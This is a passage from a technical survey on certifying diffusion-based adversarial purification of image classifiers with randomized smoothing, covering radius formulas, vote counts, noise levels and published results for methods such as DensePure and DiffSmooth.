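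Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, certified an unguided purifier like DiffPure by treating the whole reverse process and the classifier as one random function applied to a noisy image. They left certification of their guided purifier to future work. That purifier starts from pure noise and, at every step, steers towards a freshly noised version of the submitted image, so it uses many noisy versions of the image for each vote, whereas the theorem allows for one.

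### Smoothing with a diffusion model

Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and called the method diffusion denoised smoothing. The only mathematical obstacle is that smoothing and diffusion add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing adds noise to the full-strength image, giving x + σz. A diffusion model expects an image that has also been shrunk towards zero, √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Multiplying the smoothing version by √α gives

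√α · x + √α · σz,

and the two match when ασ² = 1 − α, or

σ² = (1 − α)/α.

To label an image, the system then goes through these steps:

1. Find the timestep of the diffusion model at which (1 − α)/α equals σ².
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the submitted image, and multiply the result by √α.
3. Run the denoising network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the label as one vote.
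5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise, and return the label with the most votes.

For example, a noise level of 0.25 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. The matching timestep has (1 − α)/α = 0.5² = 0.25, so α = 0.8. Carlini and colleagues halve the final radius to convert it back to the 0-to-1 scale.

Wu and colleagues used √(1 − α) in their radius formula instead of √((1 − α)/α), which leaves out the shrinking of the image. Their experiment used a value of 0.59, but the full expression gives 0.73. The error is safe because it makes the radius smaller than the theorem allows on the diffusion model's own pixel scale.

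A diffusion model usually removes noise over many steps. In each step, the network estimates the fully clean image, and the sampler mixes this estimate with the current noisy image and some new noise. Carlini and colleagues use only the first estimate. It is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, whereas the full process produces sharp details that may belong to a different object. They found that standard classifiers were more accurate on the blurry images. Their explanation is that the first noisy image already contains all the available information about the original, and adding more noise can only destroy some of it.

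A single step also takes much less compute, which matters when a certificate needs tens of thousands of votes. The proof holds for either method.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the standard procedure, from Cohen and colleagues, estimates it using two separate batches of votes. The first batch, usually 100 votes, is used only to guess the winning label. The second, usually 100,000, is used to measure how often that label occurs. If the same batch were used for both steps, the chance variation that helped a label win would also inflate its measured share.

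The procedure then calculates a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the value of p_A at which the chance of a vote count at least as high as the observed one equals the failure probability, usually 0.1%. The lower bound replaces p_A in the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "cat". The observed share is 99%, and the lower bound is about 98.9%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. So the image counts towards certified accuracy at the standard L2 budget of 0.5 if it really shows a cat.

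The formula from the proof also gives the smallest share of cat votes that is possible after an attack of a given size.

| L2 norm of the perturbation | Guaranteed share of "cat" votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.57 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% |

With 80,000 votes for "cat", the lower bound would be about 79.6% and the radius only 0.21. If the lower bound is 50% or less, the procedure abstains, returning neither a label nor a radius.

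Some abstentions are unnecessary. If "cat" had a true share of 45% and no other label had more than 10%, the general formula would give a radius of 0.14. The simplified formula gives none, because it counts all the other votes as votes for a single rival. Cohen and colleagues accept these abstentions because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

The number of votes also limits the radius, because a finite sample can't show that p_A is exactly 1, even if every vote agrees. With n unanimous votes and a failure probability of η, the lower bound on p_A is η^(1/n).

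| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A (η = 0.1%) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in votes adds less to the guaranteed radius than the one before, and collecting them is slow. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images a second. At that rate, 100,000 votes take about two minutes.

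The failure probability applies to each image separately. Sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing too large a radius for any given image, so a few certificates in a test set of 10,000 images could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a small correction for this, which most papers leave out. If the procedure certifies 63% of 10,000 images, then with 99% confidence the smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 62.8% of the 10,000.

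When a system certifies several things at once, the failure probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues certify both the noise level and the label, so they allow each certificate half of the total failure probability.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to g, the whole system of adding noise, purifying, classifying and voting. It doesn't apply to the original classifier, as Salman and colleagues point out, or to a single pass through the purifier. In the example above, an attack with an L2 norm of 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 61% of the votes, so g still returns "cat". But a system that purified the image once and used the resulting label could be wrong up to 39% of the time.

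g is defined by an unlimited number of votes, so a real system can only approximate it. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues take fewer votes and run a statistical test on the top two labels. If the lead isn't statistically significant, the system abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, their system abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 votes, most of the abstentions were on images that g would have mislabelled anyway.

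An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may leave the correct label so narrowly ahead that the system nearly always abstains. The certificate still holds because g still has the right label, but the user gets no answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the correct label keeps a clear lead. In the example, a radius of 0.5 instead of 0.57 would guarantee that label a share of at least 61%.

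The classifier must also draw the noise for its votes after the attacker has chosen the image. An attacker who knew the exact noise in advance could design a perturbation for those noisy copies.

The certified ball is centred on the image the system receives. In a published test, this is normally a clean image from the test set. In use, an attacker may already have altered the image, and a large radius is no evidence that it is genuine. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the attacker's change is smaller than the radius certified around the altered image, the original lies inside the ball and g gives it the same label. If the change is larger, the original may have had a different label, however large the radius.

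The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A purifier that turned every input into the same grey square would give a unanimous vote and an unlimited true radius, but it would get nine out of ten CIFAR-10 images wrong. Certified accuracy counts an image only if its label is also correct. A deployed system doesn't have the true label, so it can't detect a stable mistake from the radius alone. Such mistakes can be common. In the ImageNet test with 10,000 votes, 30% of the images received a label that was g's real answer but was wrong.

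### Why DiffPure's theorem is not a certificate

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. They measure the gap with the KL divergence, which reflects how easy it is to tell two distributions apart.

The theorem gives no usable figure for how fast the divergence falls. In the proof, the rate depends on another measure of the difference between the two distributions, and nobody can calculate that measure for real photographs. The theorem therefore can't be used to work out how much noise is enough for a given budget.

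The result also applies only to images as a group, a limitation that *LoRID* (2024) notes in a similar theorem for noise added in discrete steps. Two large collections of noised images can be almost indistinguishable overall even though an attack still works on a few of the images.

The same idea does give a certificate when applied to one image at a time. The KL divergence between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ is ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Pinsker's inequality then implies that the share of votes for any label can change by at most ‖δ‖₂/(2σ), so a label with a share of p_A at x keeps its majority within a radius of 2σ(p_A − ½). In the example with 99,000 cat votes, this radius is about 0.24, less than half of what Cohen's theorem gives. The certificate also depends on a vote, which DiffPure does not take.

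Nie and colleagues' second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between an individual image and its purified version, but the bound is far too loose to guarantee that the label stays the same. At a typical CIFAR-10 setting, with α at about 0.9 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, one of the noise terms alone is about 26, while the standard L2 budget is 1.

*ADBM* (2024) trains a diffusion model specifically to turn noised adversarial images back into clean ones, and includes a stronger theorem of this kind. If the training loss is small, the expected distance between the purified image and the original is also small. According to the paper, no comparably strong guarantee follows for DiffPure. But an expected distance is an average, so an attacker may still find images and perturbations for which the purifier fails.

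## How does the budget decide how much noise the purifier must handle?

The radius formula computes a radius from a noise level and a share of votes. A defender with a budget to meet starts from the required radius instead and uses the formula to find which noise levels could work and how reliably the purifier must clean the noisy copies.

### The vote share a budget requires

The certified radius of an image is at least ε if σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ≥ ε. Dividing by σ and applying Φ to both sides gives

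p_A ≥ Φ(ε/σ).

The required vote share depends only on the ratio of the budget to the noise level σ. A budget of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires the same vote share as a budget of 1.0 with σ = 0.5.

| L2 budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | over 99.9999% | 99.997% | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.87% |

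A budget of 0.5 allows the purifier and classifier together to fail on one noisy copy in 44 if σ is 0.25, one in six if σ is 0.5, and almost one in three if σ is 1.0. More noise therefore lowers the required accuracy, but it also makes each copy harder to clean.

The purifier has to remove noise that is much larger than the attacker's perturbation. On an ImageNet image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97, which is 194 times a budget of 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 image the norm is about 14, or 28 times the budget. The noise has to be this large because the attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation and the defender doesn't know it in advance, so the defender has to add the same amount of noise in every direction. Only the part of the noise that lies along the attacker's direction protects the label, and that part has a standard deviation of σ.

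Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image can take more noise than a low-resolution one before its content disappears, because its neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Averaging each block of four by four pixels, for example, cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves most objects recognisable.

Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with the right label and a p_A of at least Φ(ε/σ), so the vote shares at one noise level determine it for every budget. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, recommend reporting the distribution of p_A for a test set instead of the average radius. They prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the average is extremely sensitive to easy images. This sensitivity comes from the radius formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Raising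 p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 60% to 60.9% adds only 0.02σ.

### How many votes a budget requires

The number of votes limits the certified radius, because even a unanimous vote can't establish that p_A is exactly 1. At the usual failure probability of 0.1%, n votes can certify a radius of at most σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)), which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 votes and 3.2σ for 10,000. Certifying a budget ε therefore takes at least ln(0.001)/ln(Φ(ε/σ)) votes.

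| Budget divided by σ | Fewest votes, if all agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 301 |
| 3 | about 5,100 |
| 4 | about 218,000 |
| 5 | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues estimate that a budget-to-σ ratio of 4 takes roughly 100,000 votes, which is the right order of magnitude but not quite enough. With σ = 0.25, a budget of 2.0 is a ratio of 8 and would take about 10¹⁶ votes. At the 825 images a second that Carlini and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, certifying one image would take more than 400,000 years.

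Each budget therefore has a minimum noise level. With 10,000 votes, σ must be at least ε/3.2, or about 0.16 for a budget of 0.5, 0.31 for 1.0, 0.63 for 2.0 and 0.94 for 3.0. At this minimum, a single wrong vote loses the certificate. At a slightly higher σ of ε/3, the system may get at most three of the 10,000 votes wrong. With 100,000 votes at the same σ, it may get about 100 wrong, an error rate more than three times as high.

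The number of votes matters much less away from the ceiling. Certifying a budget of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires 97.9% of the votes to agree if the system draws 100,000, 98.2% if it draws 10,000 and 99.1% if it draws 1,000. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that drawing 10 or 100 times fewer votes commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. The loss differs between images. Cutting the votes from 100,000 to 1,000 shrinks the radius by about 12% if 90% of the votes agree, but by 35% if all of them do.

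Reducing the number of votes would help most with large models, which are impractical to run tens of thousands of times per image. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to models that answer questions about images, and conclude that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples causes little loss. That can hold only for budgets well below the ceiling, because 100 unanimous votes cannot certify more than 1.5σ at this failure probability, however they are analyzed.

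### Results by noise level

Carlini and colleagues tested diffusion denoised smoothing at the three noise levels used in earlier papers. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 votes for each of 1,000 random test images, using the BEiT classifier, which classifies 88.6% of noise-free images correctly. The results were the best of their kind in 2022 for budgets up to 1.0, but later systems have improved on them.

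| σ | Clean | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 | Sampling ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 3.20 |

Every zero lies beyond the ceiling for its row, and every other entry lies within it. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy drops from 71.1% at a budget of 0.5 to zero at 1.0, where no image could have passed even if the purifier had cleaned all 10,000 copies perfectly. The zero therefore doesn't show that attacks of size 1.0 succeed. Raising the ceiling to 1.0 would take at least 218,000 votes per image. At the latency of 1.5 seconds per image that Carlini and colleagues report for this system, the votes for one image would take nearly four days.

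The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern. With 100,000 votes and a vision transformer as the classifier, the system at σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 88.1% and certified accuracies of 63.0% at a budget of 0.5 and 45.3% at 0.75. The largest budget it could certify was 0.95, so certified accuracy at 1.0 was zero. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 77.0% and certified accuracy at 1.0 was 32.1%. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 49.5%. The heaviest noise lowered accuracy more than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. ImageNet's larger images may be part of the reason, although the classifiers also differ.

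Sun and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 system with 10,000 votes as a baseline for Dual Randomized Smoothing, which shows how the number of votes affects the results. At σ = 0.25, their clean accuracy was 1.5 points below the original, and their certified accuracy was 6 points below at a budget of 0.5 and 10 points below at 0.75 (35.3% against 45.3%). Clean accuracy hardly depends on the number of votes, so some of the difference must have another cause. But the gap is widest close to the ceiling, as expected from the calculation. At σ = 0.5, their certified accuracy was 11.2% at a budget of 1.5 and zero at 1.75. With 100,000 votes, the ceiling would have been 1.9, so some images might have passed at 1.75.

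The ceiling can also be used to check published numbers. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0 on ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 19%. But with 100,000 votes, σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.9. The correct noise level is probably σ = 1.0, because Carlini and colleagues list the same 19% next to a clean accuracy of 44%, which is the clean accuracy for σ = 1.0.

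Papers usually condense such results into one row, using the best noise level for each budget. For Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet, the row is 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%. The first number comes from the system with σ = 0.25, the next two from σ = 0.5 and the last two from σ = 1.0, so no single classifier achieves all five. Someone who wants the 29.5% at a budget of 2.0 has to accept 50.0% instead of 71.1% at 0.5, and a clean accuracy of 60.0% instead of 82.8%. Sun and colleagues observe that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii, and they choose the noise for each image separately. Jeong and Shin (2023) also do this in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*.

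The advantage over other methods also shrinks as the budget grows, and eventually reverses. At 0.5, the 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result, from a classifier trained on noisy images. At 3.0, the 13.1% was about 10 points below the best earlier result in the same comparison. The purifier itself does badly when the noise is heavy. The sampling ceiling can't account for the deficit, because the noise level was about 1.0 for both methods.

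### Why heavy noise defeats the purifier

In high dimensions, noise causes mistakes that an attack of the same strength along a single line would not. Suppose a purified classifier correctly classifies a noisy copy of an input unless the noise moves it by 1 or more in any of 100 perpendicular directions. With only one such direction, the boundary would be flat and the certified radius would be 1 at every noise level. With 100, the chances of a mistake in each direction add up, so an error is more likely.

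| σ | Votes for the right label | Radius from the formula | Most that 100,000 votes can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 99.997% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 95.8% | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 10% | none | 1.9 |

The radius can't exceed the smaller of the last two columns. The sampling ceiling limits it at low noise, and the purifier's mistakes limit it at high noise. In this example the best noise level is close to 0.2, and a defender who used 0.5 to reach a larger budget would get no certificate.

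In real images, a mistake happens when the noisy copy could plausibly have come from a picture of something else. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, describe this exactly for an ideal diffusion model that runs the full reverse process. If the process starts from a noisy image u (rescaled to full strength), it produces a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − u‖₂²/(2σ²)),

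where p(x) is the density of x among natural images. The first factor favours images that are common, and the second favours images close to u. With little noise, the second factor falls off steeply and only images very close to u have a chance. As σ grows, it flattens, so more distant images come into play and what is common counts for more.

Their analysis simplifies the purifier by letting it always return the most probable image. Take an original x and a rival x′ from another class, at a distance D from each other. Along the line between them, the purifier switches from x to x′ at a distance from x of

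D/2 + (σ²/D) · ln(p(x)/p(x′)).

If both images are equally common, the switch comes halfway between them at every noise level. If D is 4 and the rival is 100 times as common, the switch comes at a distance of 1.93 for σ = 0.25, 1.71 for σ = 0.5 and 0.85 for σ = 1.0. Heavy noise should hurt unusual images most, because the purifier replaces them with more typical ones.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to 10,000 ImageNet images, ran the full reverse process and compared each result with its original using an image classifier's internal representations. Fine detail changed gradually as the noise increased, while the class mostly survived up to a threshold about halfway through the forward process and then changed abruptly. Beyond the threshold, the new object often kept features of the original.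 A leopard turned into a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at a higher noise level into a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. The headlights of a car became the armrests of a sofa.

A certificate can fail even when most noisy copies of an image keep their class. At σ = 0.25, an image no longer meets a budget of 0.5 once the classifier assigns 2.3% of its noisy copies to another class.

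Carlini and colleagues saw the same kind of invented content, which they call hallucination, and suggest that it explains their weak results at large budgets. On this view, the denoiser produces the signal of another class instead of strengthening the faint signal of the correct one. But hallucination may be only part of the explanation, because their clearest examples come from the full reverse process at σ = 1.0, while their certified results use a single denoising step, which mostly blurs the image.

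A single step has a different weakness. As Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain, it aims at the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. When these include several kinds of object, the average is a blur that may resemble none of them. The network works by estimating the noise, z, and subtracting it. If its estimate is ẑ, the result is

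x + σ(z − ẑ),

so the same error in the estimate does twice as much damage when the noise level doubles. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between the original and the denoised image rose steadily with σ, both in L2 and on a measure of perceived similarity.

The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. To estimate how much this matters, Carlini and colleagues trained their classifiers further (fine-tuned them) on denoised images. For a Wide-ResNet, a standard convolutional network, trained only on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 85.9% at σ = 0.25 and from 65.8% to 74.5% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, it also raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1.0 from 26.1% to 36.4%. At least part of the damage from heavy noise thus occurs because the classifier hasn't been trained on the purifier's output. Fine-tuning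 can't restore information that the noise has destroyed, and even the fine-tuned network remains far below the 95.2% accuracy it reaches on clean images without noise.

The vision transformer gained less from fine-tuning. Its certified accuracy at 1.0 rose from 32.1% to 35.5%, slightly below that of the fine-tuned Wide-ResNet. The transformer was trained on many more photographs, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its better results before fine-tuning to a greater tolerance for denoised images.

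### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues had blamed fresh noise for the poorer results of the full reverse process. If they were right, a process with many steps but no fresh noise should do better. They tested this with the EDM sampler, a deterministic method that starts from the noisy image and takes 18 steps towards a clean one without adding noise. The figures below are the shares of noisy CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly after denoising.

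| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer | One step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| Vision transformer | EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The deterministic sampler performed best in every case, which reverses the earlier ranking and supports the idea that the fresh noise, not the number of steps, did the harm. The largest gain was 18 points, for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1.0. The vision transformer gained only 3 points at that noise level, and the two classifiers were almost equal with the deterministic sampler. The Wide-ResNet probably gained more because it handles blur badly, and a sampler with many steps avoids blur.

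These are accuracies on single noisy copies, so they measure the average vote share of the correct label, not certified accuracy. The two are related but can diverge. An image with 60% of its votes correct and one with 99% are both classified correctly, but at σ = 0.25 only the second has a certified radius above 0.5. A higher average vote share would normally raise certified accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues report no certificates for the EDM sampler. It runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy, so 100,000 votes would take 3.5 million runs per image.

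### Training on one noise level or many

Smoothing uses only one noise level at a time, so a denoiser can be trained for exactly that level, as Salman and colleagues did. Carlini and colleagues compared this approach with training on a range of noise levels by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10, with different ranges. They then used each model to denoise images in a single step before the same vision transformer classified them, a task on which random guessing would score 10%.

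| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three levels | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range (standard) | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The specialists were nearly useless at noise levels other than their own, and even at their own they scored lower than the standard model. At σ = 0.5, the specialist scored 60.1% and the standard model 72.3%, although the standard model was trained mostly on other noise levels. Training with very heavy noise helped at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 but lowered the score by about a point at σ = 1.0, where the model trained on noise from 0 to 1.0 did best.

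This helps explain why diffusion models overtook earlier denoisers, though model size and classifier strength also played a part. Using an earlier denoiser, Salman and colleagues certified 14% of ImageNet images at a budget of 1.0 and 6% at 1.5. With a diffusion model and a much stronger classifier, the figures were 54.3% and 38.1%.

One purifier can also serve any budget. Earlier methods needed a new denoiser or classifier for each noise level σ, so papers settled on 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With a diffusion model, the defender can choose any value in between without retraining. With 10,000 votes, any σ above 0.31 can in principle certify a budget of 1.0. Carlini and colleagues kept to the three usual levels so that others could compare the results. They certified 54.3% at this budget with σ = 0.5, and a slightly lower noise level might have certified more.

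## Can a better purifier or classifier certify a larger budget?

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so it grows with the noise level σ and with p_A, the probability that a noisy copy gets the right label. A better purifier or classifier raises p_A. This helps most at high noise, where the purifier's mistakes limit the radius. At low noise, the number of votes soon limits it instead.

### Purifying more consistently

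DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, runs the full reverse process several times on each noisy copy, with new random numbers each time. The classifier labels every result, and the most common label becomes that copy's single vote. The certificate still holds because the theorem applies to any base classifier that is a random function of the noisy copy.

Suppose each run has a 90% chance of producing the right label, whichever noisy copy it starts from. A majority vote over five runs is then right 99.1% of the time, and at σ = 0.5 the radius grows from 0.64 to 1.19. Now suppose that 90% of the copies always produce the right label and the other 10% always produce the wrong one, because the noise has made them look like something else. Repeating the runs then leaves the radius at 0.64, because DensePure can average out the purifier's own randomness but can't recover information lost to the initial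 noise.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe DensePure in *DiffSmooth* as much better than single-step denoising, but in the ImageNet comparison in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), DensePure with five runs per copy only matched or slightly exceeded single-step denoising. The 2025 paper's purifier, which guides the reverse process, beat single-step denoising by two percentage points at a radius of zero, but its lead shrank as the radius grew.

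DensePure is also slow. Zhang and colleagues timed the certification of one ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. Purifying the copies in a single step took 553 seconds, and classifying them with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, took 11 seconds. If DensePure used five runs of ten steps each, purification would take 50 times as long, or nearly eight hours per image.

DiffSmooth takes advantage of this imbalance by repeating the cheap part. It processes each noisy copy as follows:

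1. Purify the copy in one step.
2. Make several new copies of the purified image, usually 21, and add a little fresh noise to each, with a standard deviation σ′ no larger than σ.
3. Classify all of them with a network trained on noisy images, and average its confidence in each label.
4. Count the label with the highest average as one vote.

Of the two noise levels, only the first, σ, appears in the radius formula. The second round of noise is added after the first, so in the proof it is part of the base classifier. It is meant to raise p_A by making the network's output less sensitive to small differences between purified images.

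The second round of noise also makes purified images more like the ones a noise-trained network was trained on. Without it, a noise-trained version of BEiT, the large ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, had a certified accuracy of 43.8% on purified images at a budget of 1.0, compared with 54.3% for the standard version. Adding the second round raised the noise-trained version's accuracy to 63.2%. When there was no purifier, adding the second round at σ = σ′ = 0.5 cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 56.8% to 2.2%, because the two rounds of noise add up.

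These are the ImageNet results with BEiT:

| System | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier, no purifier | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| Purifier, standard classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |

Here the purifier and the noise-trained classifier together did much better than either alone. DiffSmooth certified 53.0% of images at a budget of 1.5, nearly the share that the standard combination certified at 1.0. By that comparison, it increased the certifiable budget by about half.

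The purifier added less on CIFAR-10. The strongest classifier there was a small network trained adversarially on noisy images, including extra unlabelled ones. By itself it certified 63.2% of images at a budget of 0.5 and 39.4% at 1.0. DiffSmooth raised these to 65.6% and 43.6%. Single-step denoising with a standard classifier certified 45.8% and 25.0%, so most of DiffSmooth's lead over it came from the classifier's training.

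Classifying 21 copies of each purified image instead of one raised the time per ImageNet image from 564 to 776 seconds with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, where purification is faster, the time rose from 97 to 240 seconds. DiffSmooth can save time if the defender purifies fewer copies. With 2,000 noisy copies and five classifications of each, BEiT certified 75.6% of images at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. This setup requires as many classifications as the standard method with 10,000 copies, but a fifth of the purification.

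### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

Another way to raise p_A is to drop the separate classifier. Some diffusion models accept a class label as an extra input and denoise an image better when the label is right. A diffusion classifier tries every label, measures how well the model predicts the noise with each, and uses the errors to estimate how probable each label is. One network does both jobs, which avoids the loss that occurs when a separate classifier was not trained on the purifier's output.

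*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to noisy images so that it could serve as the base classifier in smoothing. With one existing diffusion model and no extra training data, the adapted method certified over 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. But the computation grows with the number of labels, because the system has to compare them for every noisy copy. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has 1,000.

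### Training the classifier on the purifier's worst mistakes

Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on images that were corrupted with random noise and then denoised, so that the classifiers could cope with the purifier's errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise seldom produces the worst errors, so they search for noise that does.

Their training method alters the noise as an attacker would alter a perturbation. For each training image, it draws random noise, adds it, denoises the result and measures the classifier's loss. It then changes every noise value by a small step, usually a tenth of a standard deviation, in the direction that raises the loss. Finally, it adds the altered noise to the original image, denoises again and trains the classifier to give the right label. The purifier is unchanged, and certification takes no more computation than before.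 However, the defender has to train the classifier specifically for its purifier, which loses some of the convenience of using existing components.

For CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used ResNet-110, a small convolutional network, and certified 500 images with 10,000 votes each. For ImageNet, they used the base version of BEiT-v2, which has 87 million parameters, and certified only 100 images.

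| Dataset and budget | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on random noise | Fine-tuned on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 30.6% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, and the search for bad noise adds another four to six percentage points. The baseline's 42.8% at a budget of 1.0 is well above the 35.5% that Carlini and colleagues reported for their fine-tuned vision transformer, so training settings may matter about as much as the new method. The ImageNet results are based on 100 images, and the gain at a budget of 2.0 is one image.

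All three CIFAR-10 results in the last column come from a single system with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 75.2%. With the same training at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was lower, at 59.8%. This is probably because the same budget requires a much smaller vote share at the higher noise level, which outweighs the difficulty of classifying noisier images once the classifier handles heavy noise better.

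Purification still isn't always the best choice for small budgets. On MNIST, a noise-trained network without a purifier certified 98.2% of digits at a budget of 0.5, compared with 94.6% for the best result of Hedayatnia and colleagues. At a budget of 2.25, their system certified 82.6%, while the best network without a purifier certified 33.5%.

### Choosing a noise level for each image

The approaches so far raise p_A while keeping σ the same for every image, but the σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image. An image with a large, distinctive object may keep its label under heavy noise, while a less typical one may keep it only under light noise. A system that chose the best σ for each image could in principle certify both.

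Jeong and Shin's multi-scale smoothing tries several noise levels and uses the largest at which it can certify the image, though a lower level may certify a larger radius. Sun and colleagues give the example of an image whose certified radius is 0.3 at σ = 0.25, 0.4 at σ = 0.5 and 0.3 at σ = 1.0. The multi-scale rule would use σ = 1.0 and certify a radius a quarter smaller than the one available at σ = 0.5.

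Dual randomised smoothing, from Sun and colleagues, trains a network to make this choice. The system first adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to many copies of the image, denoises them and has the network vote for a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. It then smooths the image again at the winning level and votes on the label. If R_σ is the certified radius of the first vote and R_c that of the second, the final radius is min(R_σ, R_c).

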